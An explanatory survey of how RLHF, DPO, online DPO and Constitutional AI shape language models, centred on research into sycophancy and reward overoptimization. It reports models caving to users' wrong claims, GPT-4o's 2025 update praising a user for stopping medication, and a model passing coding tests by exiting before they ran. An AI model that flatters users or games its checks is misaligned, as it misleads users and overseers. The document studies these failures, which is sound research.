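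Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five gave more positive feedback on a text when the user claimed to like it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologized for correct answers, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

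Sharma and colleagues then looked for the cause in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. GPT-4 labeled 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or matched the user's beliefs, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected raters' choices. No feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential. The 5-point advantage in the rent-or-buy example is therefore realistic. Raters also favored truthful answers, so the data both encouraged and discouraged sycophancy.

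The reward model for Claude 2, trained on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness, had similarly mixed effects. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, and during it became more likely to flatter users about their work and repeat their mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of several answers from an earlier model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often.

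The clearest evidence against the reward model came from a test on 266 common misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access were also less reliable on the harder misconceptions, so hiring more of them would not have fixed the problem.

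### Where sycophancy enters training

If raters' preferences fully explained sycophancy, it would first appear when a model is trained on those preferences. Researchers can test this because some developers of open models publish a copy of the model after every stage of training.

Yao and colleagues tested 13 such copies from five model families on multiple-choice questions and found two behaviors with different origins. When the prompt contained a claim such as "I think the answer is B", even the pretrained models shifted toward B, and they gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong. When the user objected after the model had answered, the pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while every later copy gave up correct answers more often. If the user also named a wrong alternative, the later copies switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered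 correctly.

This second behavior can appear before a model is trained on preference data. In the Tülu 3 family, the model gave in most often after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO then reduced the behavior. In the OLMo 2 family, it increased at every stage. Yao and colleagues studied mainly small models that answered without reasoning first, so their results may not hold for the largest assistants.

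Other studies disagree about which training stage increases sycophancy most, even for the same model. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures how often a model abandons a right answer for a wrong one. For OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning added 8.0 percentage points to this rate, DPO added 2.2, and training with verifiable rewards added 11.7. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO and then stayed stable. The papers use different measures, which probably explains much of the conflict.

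*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), the widest survey, reports that most of the 29 model families it covers gave in to users before post-training began. Post-training raised or lowered one measure of sycophancy by a median of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer's recipe therefore mattered more than whether it included preference data.

The preference data itself contains only a weak bias. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had an AI grade how far each answer in three human preference datasets agreed with the user:

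| Dataset | Winner agreed more | Equal | Winner agreed less | More agreeable answer's win rate, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

These figures don't control for accuracy, and much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. The datasets differed most when the user was wrong. On mistaken moral or personal claims, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena. In Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study diverse values, the more agreeable answer lost slightly more often than it won. The choice of raters and their instructions can therefore change the bias without a change of method.

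Ordinary quality checks may miss bias caused by raters' working conditions. Suppliers often look for raters who disagree with the rest, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that these conditions can bias many raters in the same direction, so that they agree with one another.

Replacing the raters with an AI judge does not guarantee a better result. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude to write grading instructions for 20 values chosen as likely to encourage agreement, including supportiveness and social harmony. The request did not mention sycophancy, but the instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained copies of a small Llama model with GRPO. After 1,000 steps, models trained to promote these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with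 36.9% for models trained on the opposite values. The gap had been 0.3 points after 10 steps. Among 20 randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

The OLMo 3 results also show that sycophancy can spread without human raters. Some of OLMo 3's DPO data paired answers from a stronger and a weaker model and labeled the stronger model's answer as preferred. Training on those pairs alone made OLMo 3 more sycophantic than training on all the DPO data did. The result depended on how sycophantic the stronger and weaker models were.

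### The law of overoptimization

Sycophancy can arise even when the reward model predicts raters' choices perfectly. Reward models also make errors, so the model being trained can raise its score without giving answers that raters prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this second problem gets worse with training.

Human labels for such an experiment would have been expensive, so the researchers used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labeled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, then optimized language models against the proxies and recorded the gold model's scores for the results.

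The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed these formulas:

- Picking the best of n answers: d × (a − b × d)
- Reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

Here a reflects the early gains and b the strength of the later decline. With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the first formula peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and falls back to zero at d = 5. The peak corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues worked out this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

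Larger proxies and more preference data delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the model's gold score at a given distance from its starting point, although Gao and colleagues warn that other training settings might change this result. The formula implies that collecting fresh comparisons during training should raise the final score, which gives labs that use RLHF a technical reason to keep buying them.

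*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) extended the law to include the amount of preference data and tested the new formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the original formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods.

These experiments treat the gold model's scores as the truth, so none of them measures the harm from raters' own mistakes. If the gold model scored flattery highly, a flattering answer would count as an improvement. The law describes the gap between a reward model and the source of its training labels, whereas the rent-or-buy example concerns a fault in that source.

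Developers can narrow the first gap without abandoning reward models. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a question asking for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. One popular reward model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, although both answers were correct. It gave −18.8, slightly above Farah's score, to Jack Sock, who had not won. A language model can learn to optimize for such meaningless differences. The paper's method estimates the reward model's uncertainty and gives the same reward to answers whose scores are too close to separate. On tests of mathematics and instruction following, the method was never significantly worse than using the original scores and was often much better.

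### Which flaws better practice can fix

Casper and colleagues sorted RLHF's known problems into those that developers could fix with better practice and those inherent in the method. Sycophancy appears in both groups:

| Problem | Classification | Reason or example |
|---|---|---|
| Raters have biases, and models pander to them | Fixable | Developers can choose and instruct raters differently. |
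| Raters make careless mistakes | Fixable | Pay per example encourages them to hurry. |
| Raters cannot see everything relevant | Fixable | A robotic hand learned to look as if it was grasping a ball, because raters saw only a flat image. |
| Raters cannot judge difficult work | Inherent | With unlimited time, people still missed over half of the critical errors in summaries. |
| Models can mislead raters | Inherent | A confident falsehood can earn approval. |
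| The reward is an imperfect stand-in for the goal | Inherent | Strong optimization exploits whatever the reward gets wrong. |

A lab could thus discourage empty praise by telling raters to penalize it. But the crowdworkers' trouble with hard misconceptions shows that this instruction would not help with false answers that raters believe.

Casper and colleagues also argue that some information loss is inherent in the type of feedback. Suppose answer A is always worth 1 to a rater. Answer B is worth 10, but raters recognize its value only 40% of the time and otherwise judge it worthless. A wins 60% of the comparisons, even though B's ratings would average 4. Pairwise comparisons therefore favor answers that raters reliably find acceptable over ones they sometimes find excellent. Numerical ratings would preserve the difference, if people could give them consistently.

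Some of these flaws are less specific to RLHF than the word "inherent" suggests. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that many of the problems also occur elsewhere in machine learning. Any method that depends on human judgment has trouble when people cannot assess the model's work, so a lab that replaced RLHF would escape this flaw only if the new method used a better source of judgment.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

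The best-known case of sycophancy began on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon reported that the model praised trivial messages and endorsed dangerous decisions. In one widely shared exchange, it congratulated someone for stopping psychiatric medication. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on April 28 and published a short explanation on April 29 and a detailed one on May 2.

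In its detailed account, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. This weakened the primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It also said that several other changes might have contributed, and that ChatGPT's memory of a user could worsen the problem in some cases.

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the new version because of the positive results, and later said that this had been the wrong decision.

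It then promised to test for sycophancy, to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch even when the numbers looked good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release.

This episode is poor evidence that pairwise comparisons cause sycophancy. Thumbs-up ratings come from users instead of trained raters, and users rate one answer at a time. They also rate answers to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues suggest that this should produce more sycophancy, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer answers that agree with it. They have not tested the idea, but it fits what happened to GPT-4o.

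The episode is better evidence of the loop between training and testing. OpenAI trained the update partly on whether users liked its answers, then treated users' approval of the update as a sign that the training had worked. The testers who noticed the problem judged the model differently, and OpenAI gave their opinion less weight.

### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Labs now report on sycophancy when they release models. Anthropic said Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower than its predecessor on tests of sycophancy and of encouraging users' delusions, and Google DeepMind said Gemini 3 was less sycophantic than earlier versions.

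In October 2026, in a study separate from the labs' launch reports, Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta compared 14 models from five developers. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement with doubtful claims, and an AI grader marked whether each model agreed when it should have objected. The grader matched human judgments about 92% of the time. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% for the best model to 48% for the worst. The average was 34% when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement and 14% when the user seemed open to it.

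Inappropriate agreement rose in every model when a one-paragraph profile of the user came directly before the message. The average increase was 7 percentage points, with 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Someone else's profile had little effect. Because the profile affects the model during use, a lab could remove the bias from its preference data and still see it return when ChatGPT or Claude uses stored information about a user.

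The newest models in the study included Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it does not cover the leading models of late 2026. It still shows that sycophancy was avoidable but not solved. Some Claude models showed almost none, whereas Claude 1.3 had apologized for nearly every correct answer in a 2023 test. The two tests are too different for an exact comparison, and Anthropic changed much else about its training between them, but the contrast makes it hard to argue that a lab must abandon human feedback entirely to control sycophancy.

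### When a program checks the answer

RLVR replaces the reward model with a program, so no rater can favor a flattering answer. But the program may check less than its designers intended. If a coding task asks for a function that sorts any list and the program tests it on only three lists, a model can get the full reward by storing the three expected results. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers described a model in training that passed coding tests without doing the task, in some cases by making its code exit before all the tests had run.

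Shapira and colleagues would call this a failure of specification. Developers can inspect and correct a faulty test, unlike a rater's taste, and they can add tests or stop the model from changing them. But Casper and colleagues cite proofs that a stand-in for a complex goal can almost always be exploited, and experiments in which more capable models exploited their rewards more often. They also list resistance to reward hacking as one of RLHF's advantages over handwritten rewards, since a reward model can learn requirements that nobody thought to put into a formula.

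Switching to program-checked rewards can therefore remove the raters' bias without stopping reward hacking. It may not remove sycophancy either, since OLMo 3 abandoned more correct answers after RLVR in one of the two studies. That study's measurements do not explain the increase. Rewarding correct solutions does not directly train a model to defend an answer when a user objects, unless the training includes such objections.

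### Why labs repaired RLHF

Labs responded to these problems mainly with better rewards, different data and new tests. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update and changed how it approved later versions, but it kept training models on human feedback. A company locked in to RLHF would behave this way. Each repair takes less work than developing a new method, but the total work may grow as large as David warned.

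A company would behave the same way if the method were worth repairing. In April 2025, OpenAI had no obvious replacement that would have avoided sycophancy. DPO learns from the same comparisons, supervised fine-tuning can also make a model give in to users, and a program cannot check whether advice about a home or a marriage is too flattering. An AI judge with written instructions was a more serious candidate, but its instructions would have had to avoid rewarding agreement. Even a new company with no investment in RLHF would have needed some way to judge ordinary conversations.

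The case for lock-in is stronger for testing. OpenAI could have measured sycophancy before the launch using the publicly available tests that Sharma and colleagues published in 2023. Adding them would have cost little and required no new training method. Instead, OpenAI relied on evaluations that had worked for earlier releases and on whether users liked the model. It added a sycophancy test only after the public had found the problem.

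## What direct preference optimization removed and what it kept

Beginning in late 2023, many developers of open models adopted Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which requires neither PPO nor a separate reward model. How easily they switched is evidence about lock-in, as is some of them later bringing the reward model back.

### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

DPO begins with the exact solution to the RLHF objective:

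best probability of y = starting probability of y × exp(r(y)/β) ÷ Z

In RLHF, developers first learn the scores r and then search for the model that fits them. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around to find which scores would make a given model the ideal one. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

r(y) = β × log(probability of y ÷ starting probability of y) + β × log Z

The logarithm in the first term is the answer's log-ratio. It is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if training has made it less likely.

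The two explanations of why the sky is blue provide a check. The starting model gave A 20% of the time and B 80%. With scores of 2 and 1 and β = 1, the ideal model gives A about 40% of the time and B about 60%. The log-ratios are then roughly 0.7 and −0.3, and log Z is roughly 1.3. Adding log Z to each log-ratio recovers the original scores of 2 and 1.

Nobody can compute Z for a real model, but it is the same for all answers to one prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. When the new expression for r replaces each score, the two copies of β × log Z cancel:

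P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β × (log-ratio of A − log-ratio of B))

Everything on the right is now easy to compute from two language models, the one in training and the frozen starting model. DPO adjusts the model in training so that the formula assigns a high probability to the choices that raters made. For each comparison, it minimizes

loss = −log sigmoid(β × (log-ratio of preferred answer − log-ratio of rejected answer))

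Before training, both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose that after some training the preferred answer has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected one −1, with β = 0.1. The model is now about 7.4 times as likely as the starting model to write the preferred answer and 0.37 times as likely to write the rejected one. The difference between the log-ratios is 3, and multiplying it by β gives 0.3. Sigmoid(0.3) is 0.574, so the loss falls to about 0.55.

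Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The update is larger when the model's log-ratios put the pair in the wrong order. In this example its weight is 0.43, and swapping the two log-ratios would raise it to 0.57. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

### Which components DPO kept

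| Component | In DPO |
|---|---|
| Judging finished outputs | Kept. Each log-ratio covers a whole answer. |
| Pairwise comparisons | Kept. The loss needs a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. |
| Human raters | Unchanged. The loss is the same whether a person or an AI made the choice. |
| Learned reward model | Dropped as a separate model. The language model's log-ratios take the place of its scores. |
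| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | The loop is gone, and the model trains on stored answers. The starting model and β remain in the loss. |

DPO needs two models during training where PPO needs four, and it avoids the slow work of generating new answers as it trains. In principle this loses nothing, because Rafailov and colleagues prove that log-ratios between the trained model's probabilities and a reference model's can represent any scores that fit the Bradley–Terry formula, apart from a constant for each prompt. Their paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", and this implicit reward model makes DPO a borderline case under Casper and colleagues' definition of RLHF, which requires reward modeling.

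In practice, DPO gives up the ability to score answers to new prompts with a separate reward model. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, tested how much this ability can help. They ran PPO on prompts from the training set of GSM8K, a collection of school math problems, and scored the answers with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The trained model's accuracy on the test problems rose from 46% to 62%, without any new comparisons. But adding extra math and coding prompts to a general training set did not improve overall results.

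### How quickly developers switched

In the paper that introduced DPO, posted in May 2023, Rafailov and colleagues reported that GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Human raters comparing the two methods' summaries preferred DPO's 58% of the time. The evidence on dialogue was weaker. A public model trained with PPO did no better than a base model in their tests, so they used the best of 128 answers as a rough substitute for PPO. None of their models had more than 6 billion parameters.

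DPO caught on that autumn because Zephyr, and then Tülu 2, used a learning rate of 0.0000005. Ivison and colleagues later tried rates ten times higher and ten times lower, along with several values of β, and found that Zephyr's settings worked best. The delay since May therefore came from not knowing the right learning rate, rather than from the difficulty of leaving PPO. Mistral, a French AI company, used DPO for Mixtral-Instruct. In 2024, Meta used it for Llama 3 and Ai2 used it for Tülu 3.

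Most early adopters of DPO had little to give up, since they had never run PPO on a large scale. Meta is a better test of whether investing in PPO made it hard to leave. It had working software and experienced staff from training Llama 2's chat models with PPO. It still changed methods for the next generation about a year later, so any such effect on Meta was small.

Switching from RLHF to DPO was easy partly because both use the same data. Rafailov and colleagues expected developers to reuse public preference datasets instead of collecting new ones, and a lab that changed methods could keep its raters, instructions and file formats. DPO also made pairwise comparisons useful to teams that could not manage PPO, which probably entrenched the format further.

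Not everyone switched to DPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, pointed out that the most successful products, ChatGPT and Claude, were trained with PPO, while the best results on academic benchmarks often came from DPO. The large labs might have stayed with PPO out of habit or because it worked better for them.

### Whether PPO trains better models

Xu and colleagues compared the methods on safety and programming. They also tested iterative DPO, in which the model generates new answers, a reward model or a program labels them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs before the next round.

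| Test | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, Llama 2 7B | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Introductory coding problems solved in five tries, Code Llama 34B | 38.6% | Not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Competition coding problems solved, Code Llama 34B | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

In the last test, each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and could submit ten of them.

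DPO reached only 55.4% on safety when trained on the original comparisons, because the starting model had learned from a different kind of text than the comparisons contained. Further fine-tuning on safe answers raised this to 71.8%, and removing pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe raised it to 95.8%. PPO reached 99.5% without either step. Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety but produced much less helpful answers.

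The coding results are harder to interpret. The model that scored zero after DPO wrote many meaningless fragments of code, which suggests that training had broken it. PPO also did badly without three refinements that Xu and colleagues recommend, solving only 18.0% of the introductory problems, less than half as many as the SFT model. Normalizing the estimates of how much better each answer was than expected raised the figure to 38.1%, using larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the one in training raised it to 44.4%.

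A team that did not know these refinements could reasonably have concluded that PPO was harmful. PPO's advantage therefore depended partly on experience, which labs that had used it since 2022 were more likely to have. Arthur described this kind of learning by use, and it could make PPO the right choice for an established lab but not for a newcomer.

Ivison and colleagues found a much smaller gap. They trained a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model with PPO and DPO on five preference datasets, using the same comparisons for both. Across 11 benchmarks, PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average, a statistically significant difference. It was better at coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but worse at truthfulness (by 2.5). They note that PPO takes considerably more computation, though they did not measure how much. If both methods had the same compute budget, some of PPO's lead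 could disappear.

The choice of preference data mattered far more than the choice between DPO and PPO. Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on 14 datasets, and the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 before preference training. The best dataset was UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated answers separately on qualities such as helpfulness. The worst was a set of votes from Chatbot Arena, which lowered the model's safety score from 91.8 to 58.1.

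PPO did better than DPO in both studies, but only slightly in the better-controlled one. Labs that kept PPO were therefore not rejecting a clearly better method, and small teams that chose DPO got simpler training with little loss in performance.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

DPO removed the separate reward model, but language models trained with it can still get worse as training continues, much as they do in RLHF when they exploit a reward model's errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested DPO and two related methods on models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. For each, it used seven values of β, which sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the ones in the dataset. As the trained models moved away from the starting model, their win rates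 first rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, the largest models were often at their best after a quarter of the training data. The smallest model began to decline almost at once.

This happens because the loss measures only the difference between two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 give the same loss, 0.55, as +2 and −1, although in the first case the model has become less likely to write either answer. The lost probability must go to other answers, and the comparison contains no information about how good those answers are.

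Xu and colleagues illustrate this with three possible answers. Suppose the starting model writes A half the time, B the other half, and never C, and the only comparison in the data prefers A to B. DPO's loss reaches its minimum when the model stops writing B, even if it then writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time. RLHF's objective rules this out because the KL penalty is infinite for an answer that the starting model would never give. A real language model gives every answer at least a tiny probability, so the contrast is weaker in practice. But PPO applies the penalty to answers the model is currently writing, whereas DPO uses only the stored ones.

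In the overoptimization study, the models' win rates improved at first while the preferred answers became less likely, and dropped only after the probabilities of those answers had fallen further. A developer therefore can't tell from these probabilities alone when to stop training. The study also found little or no relation between how well a DPO model's log-ratios ranked pairs of answers and how good its own answers were, so developers have to generate answers and judge them, which is some of the work DPO was supposed to save.

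One method related to DPO, called Identity-mapping Preference Optimization (IPO), changes the loss to limit this drift. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a preference that is certain corresponds to an infinite difference in scores. If the data always prefers A to B, DPO's loss therefore keeps falling however far apart the model pushes them. IPO does without the Bradley–Terry assumption and sets a fixed target. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, write its loss as

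loss = (log-ratio of preferred answer − log-ratio of rejected answer − 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.1, the target difference is 5. In the earlier example the difference is 3, so the loss is 4. Training widens the difference only until it reaches 5. In the overoptimization study, IPO declined less than DPO, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline. IPO still needs pairs of finished answers, so it improves on DPO without changing the data developers have to collect.

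### Why a separate reward model can still help

PPO's advantage over DPO is odd when both use the same comparisons, because a reward model can contain no more information about people's preferences than the data it learned from. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under ideal conditions, training a reward model first leads to the same result as direct training. The main condition is that the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of scores.

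They then tested whether this holds in practice, using the DPO loss throughout to rule out differences between PPO and DPO themselves. One group of models trained on the original human comparisons of summaries. The other trained on pairs made from the best and worst of 25 new answers to each prompt, as ranked by a reward model trained on those same comparisons. The second, online version had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher, as judged by GPT-4o, and the gap stayed about the same when they reduced the amount of data.

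Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the online version's advantage. Nearly tripling its prompts barely helped, so the advantage did not come from having more examples. The KL penalty could not fully explain it either, since both versions used the same one. The explanation that held up best in their tests is that judging an answer is simpler than writing one. They compare this to a maze, where checking a path only requires seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but finding one requires knowing which way to turn at every point. A reward model can learn the simpler task from limited data, and reinforcement learning then finds answers that the model scores highly. DPO has to learn the harder task directly from the same data.

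If this explanation is right, the online version's advantage should disappear when writing is as easy as judging. Swamy and colleagues tested this by asking for summaries of only two words, and the advantage shrank to about one point. It also disappeared when the score measured overlap with a particular human-written summary. Judging is then no easier than writing, because a judge would have to know that summary and could copy it. These are good tests because either could have contradicted the explanation. But all the experiments used summarization and fairly small models. Swamy and colleagues expect a larger advantage on long tasks with many steps but did not test that.

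The result supports keeping RLHF's separately learned reward model and its practice of having the language model write fresh answers. It doesn't support keeping PPO in particular, because the online version did well without it.

### Changing the pairs and restoring the reward model

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses single answers marked as approved or rejected instead of pairs. Its loss compares each answer's log-ratio with a general reference level rather than with the log-ratio of a rival answer. A lab could use KTO on users' thumbs-up ratings, but with the same risk of flattery as in GPT-4o, because KTO changes the format of the feedback but not its source.

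In 2024, Ivison and colleagues wrote that DPO and its successors, including KTO and IPO, had mostly performed about equally well in comparisons. DPO nevertheless remained the most popular. The supply of paired data may have favored methods that use pairs, but developers may also have seen no reason to replace a method that worked, so DPO's popularity is only weak evidence that pairs are locked in.

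Viano and colleagues provide better evidence that the pairwise format has a cost. Because a pair does not show how far apart the answers were, DPO pushes down the rejected one even when it was nearly as good as the preferred one. Their method, RDPO, adds the difference between the two answers' ratings to the loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(β × difference in log-ratios − (β/β₁) × difference in ratings)

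When the ratings differ greatly, the model has to separate the answers further before the loss becomes small. The setting β₁ controls how much the ratings count, and a developer who trusts them less would make β₁ larger. Viano and colleagues prove that accurate ratings can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. In their tests on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, RDPO had a higher average win rate on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard than DPO and IPO.

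Developers often have such ratings already, as in UltraFeedback, but discard them when they convert the data to pairs. These results suggest that discarding the ratings makes models somewhat worse, and that using them would require changing only the loss. The main limitation is that both benchmarks use an AI judge to compare answers, so they can't detect improvements that such a judge would miss.

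Online DPO makes a larger change, because it restores fresh answers generated during training and usually the reward model too. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal et al., 2026) describes how Mistral used it for models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. For each prompt, the current model writes two answers. A reward model reads them together and estimates the probability that each is the preferred one, and a modified DPO loss weights each answer by that probability. If one answer has a 70% chance of being preferred, the update still favors it, but less strongly than if it were simply labeled the winner. This keeps some of the information about the strength of the preference that an ordinary pair discards.

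Fresh answers also let Mistral correct faults that appear only when the model generates its own answers. For example, an answer that repeats itself endlessly automatically loses the comparison. A stored dataset would show this fault only if an earlier model had shared it. Liu and colleagues report that the online version matched people's preferences significantly better than offline DPO or SFT.

Mistral also used online DPO as the last step for its reasoning models, after training them with GRPO. Scores on chat benchmarks rose substantially for the two larger models. The smallest showed no significant gain on public benchmarks, but it did better in Mistral's own human evaluations, so the company released the version trained with online DPO. Mistral thus used human preferences both as the target of training and as the basis for choosing which version to release.

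The extra steps bring back much of the computation that DPO had removed. In *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues note that the model has to write several answers to every prompt and the reward model has to score them before training. Their method first estimates which prompts would change the model most and generates answers only for those. On models with up to 8 billion parameters, it cut the computation to about a third without making the results worse.

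Mistral used DPO for Mixtral-Instruct, but later added a reward model and freshly generated answers to its training, without using PPO. This made training more complicated, so inertia is a poor explanation for the change. More likely, these parts of RLHF improve the model enough to justify the added complexity.

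## From Constitutional AI to training on written principles

DPO changed how labs use preference judgments but not who makes them. In December 2022, weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model makes some of these judgments by following written principles. By 2026, Anthropic was also training Claude on essays and stories about its principles, which requires no comparisons. It added these documents after finding a serious gap in its older safety training.

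### How Constitutional AI works

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, started with a model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it also helped with harmful requests. To make a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers, they wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution.

In the first stage, the model corrects its own answers. Suppose a user asks for help breaking into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app. Given a written instruction to identify what is harmful about its answer, the model responds that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. Then, instructed to write a new answer, it advises against the idea. The researchers repeated this critique and revision four times for each of about 183,000 prompts, choosing a principle at random each time. They then fine-tuned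 a pretrained model on the revised answers and on the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. Another language model judges the answers against a single principle and has to choose one. One of the principles is to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

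The judge's probabilities also measure how strongly it favors one answer. If it gives "A" a probability of 60% and "B" 20%, with the rest on other words, A's share of the two is 75%. The preference model, which is Anthropic's name for a reward model, is trained to predict this share instead of a certain win for A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 75% chance of winning corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.75 ÷ 0.25), or about 1.1, whereas a target of 100% would push the two scores apart without limit.

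When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, it gave one answer a probability close to 100% every time. The researchers therefore limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which keeps the score difference to at most about 0.4. Without this limit, the assistant learned to give more extreme answers.

The researchers trained one preference model on the judge's 183,000 choices and about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness. They then used the same reinforcement learning as in RLHF.

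Constitutional AI therefore replaced only one of RLHF's five components, the human raters, and only for harmlessness. People still decided which answers were helpful, and the model that wrote the critiques had been trained on their comparisons. Bai and colleagues expected that a lab could eventually do without human judgments of helpfulness too, but did not try it. Flattery is mainly a problem of helpfulness, so raters' preference for agreement remained in the training data. Sharma and colleagues found that the preference model for Claude 2, which was trained on the same mixture of human and AI judgments, sometimes favored sycophantic answers.

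### AI judges compared with human raters

Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to talk to pairs of models with 52 billion parameters and choose the better answers. The workers judged the Constitutional AI models more harmless than models trained on human judgments of both helpfulness and harmlessness. The older models often refused sensitive questions with a stock phrase, while the Constitutional AI models almost never did and usually explained their objections instead.

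The comparison between human and AI judges was uneven. When Anthropic collected the human data, it asked workers to pick the more harmless answer, which rewarded evasive refusals. For the new test, it told workers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The RLHF models were therefore tested on a different standard from the one they were trained on, whereas Anthropic wrote the AI judge's principles after deciding to discourage evasion. Collecting new human comparisons under the new instructions might have closed much of the gap.

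The experiment better supports a practical advantage, which is that Anthropic could change what its judge rewards by rewriting a few sentences and running the judge again. With human raters, it would have had to pay for new comparisons. When the assistant became too accusatory, for example, the researchers reworded some principles and its tone seemed to improve. They also argue that people can read a list of principles but can't summarize what tens of thousands of comparisons teach a model.

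In a more direct test, the researchers wrote or reused 438 pairs of answers and checked how often different judges picked the better one. Preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels still did better than language models that reasoned before choosing, but the language models came close. The trend suggested that language models with more than 52 billion parameters would match the preference models.

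Later comparisons have not isolated the effect of using an AI judge instead of human judges. Among the 14 preference datasets that Ivison and colleagues tested, the best had ratings from GPT-4 and the worst had votes from Chatbot Arena's users, but the two also differed in their prompts and answers. An AI judge can also reward the wrong thing if its instructions are flawed, as with the instructions for social harmony that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested.

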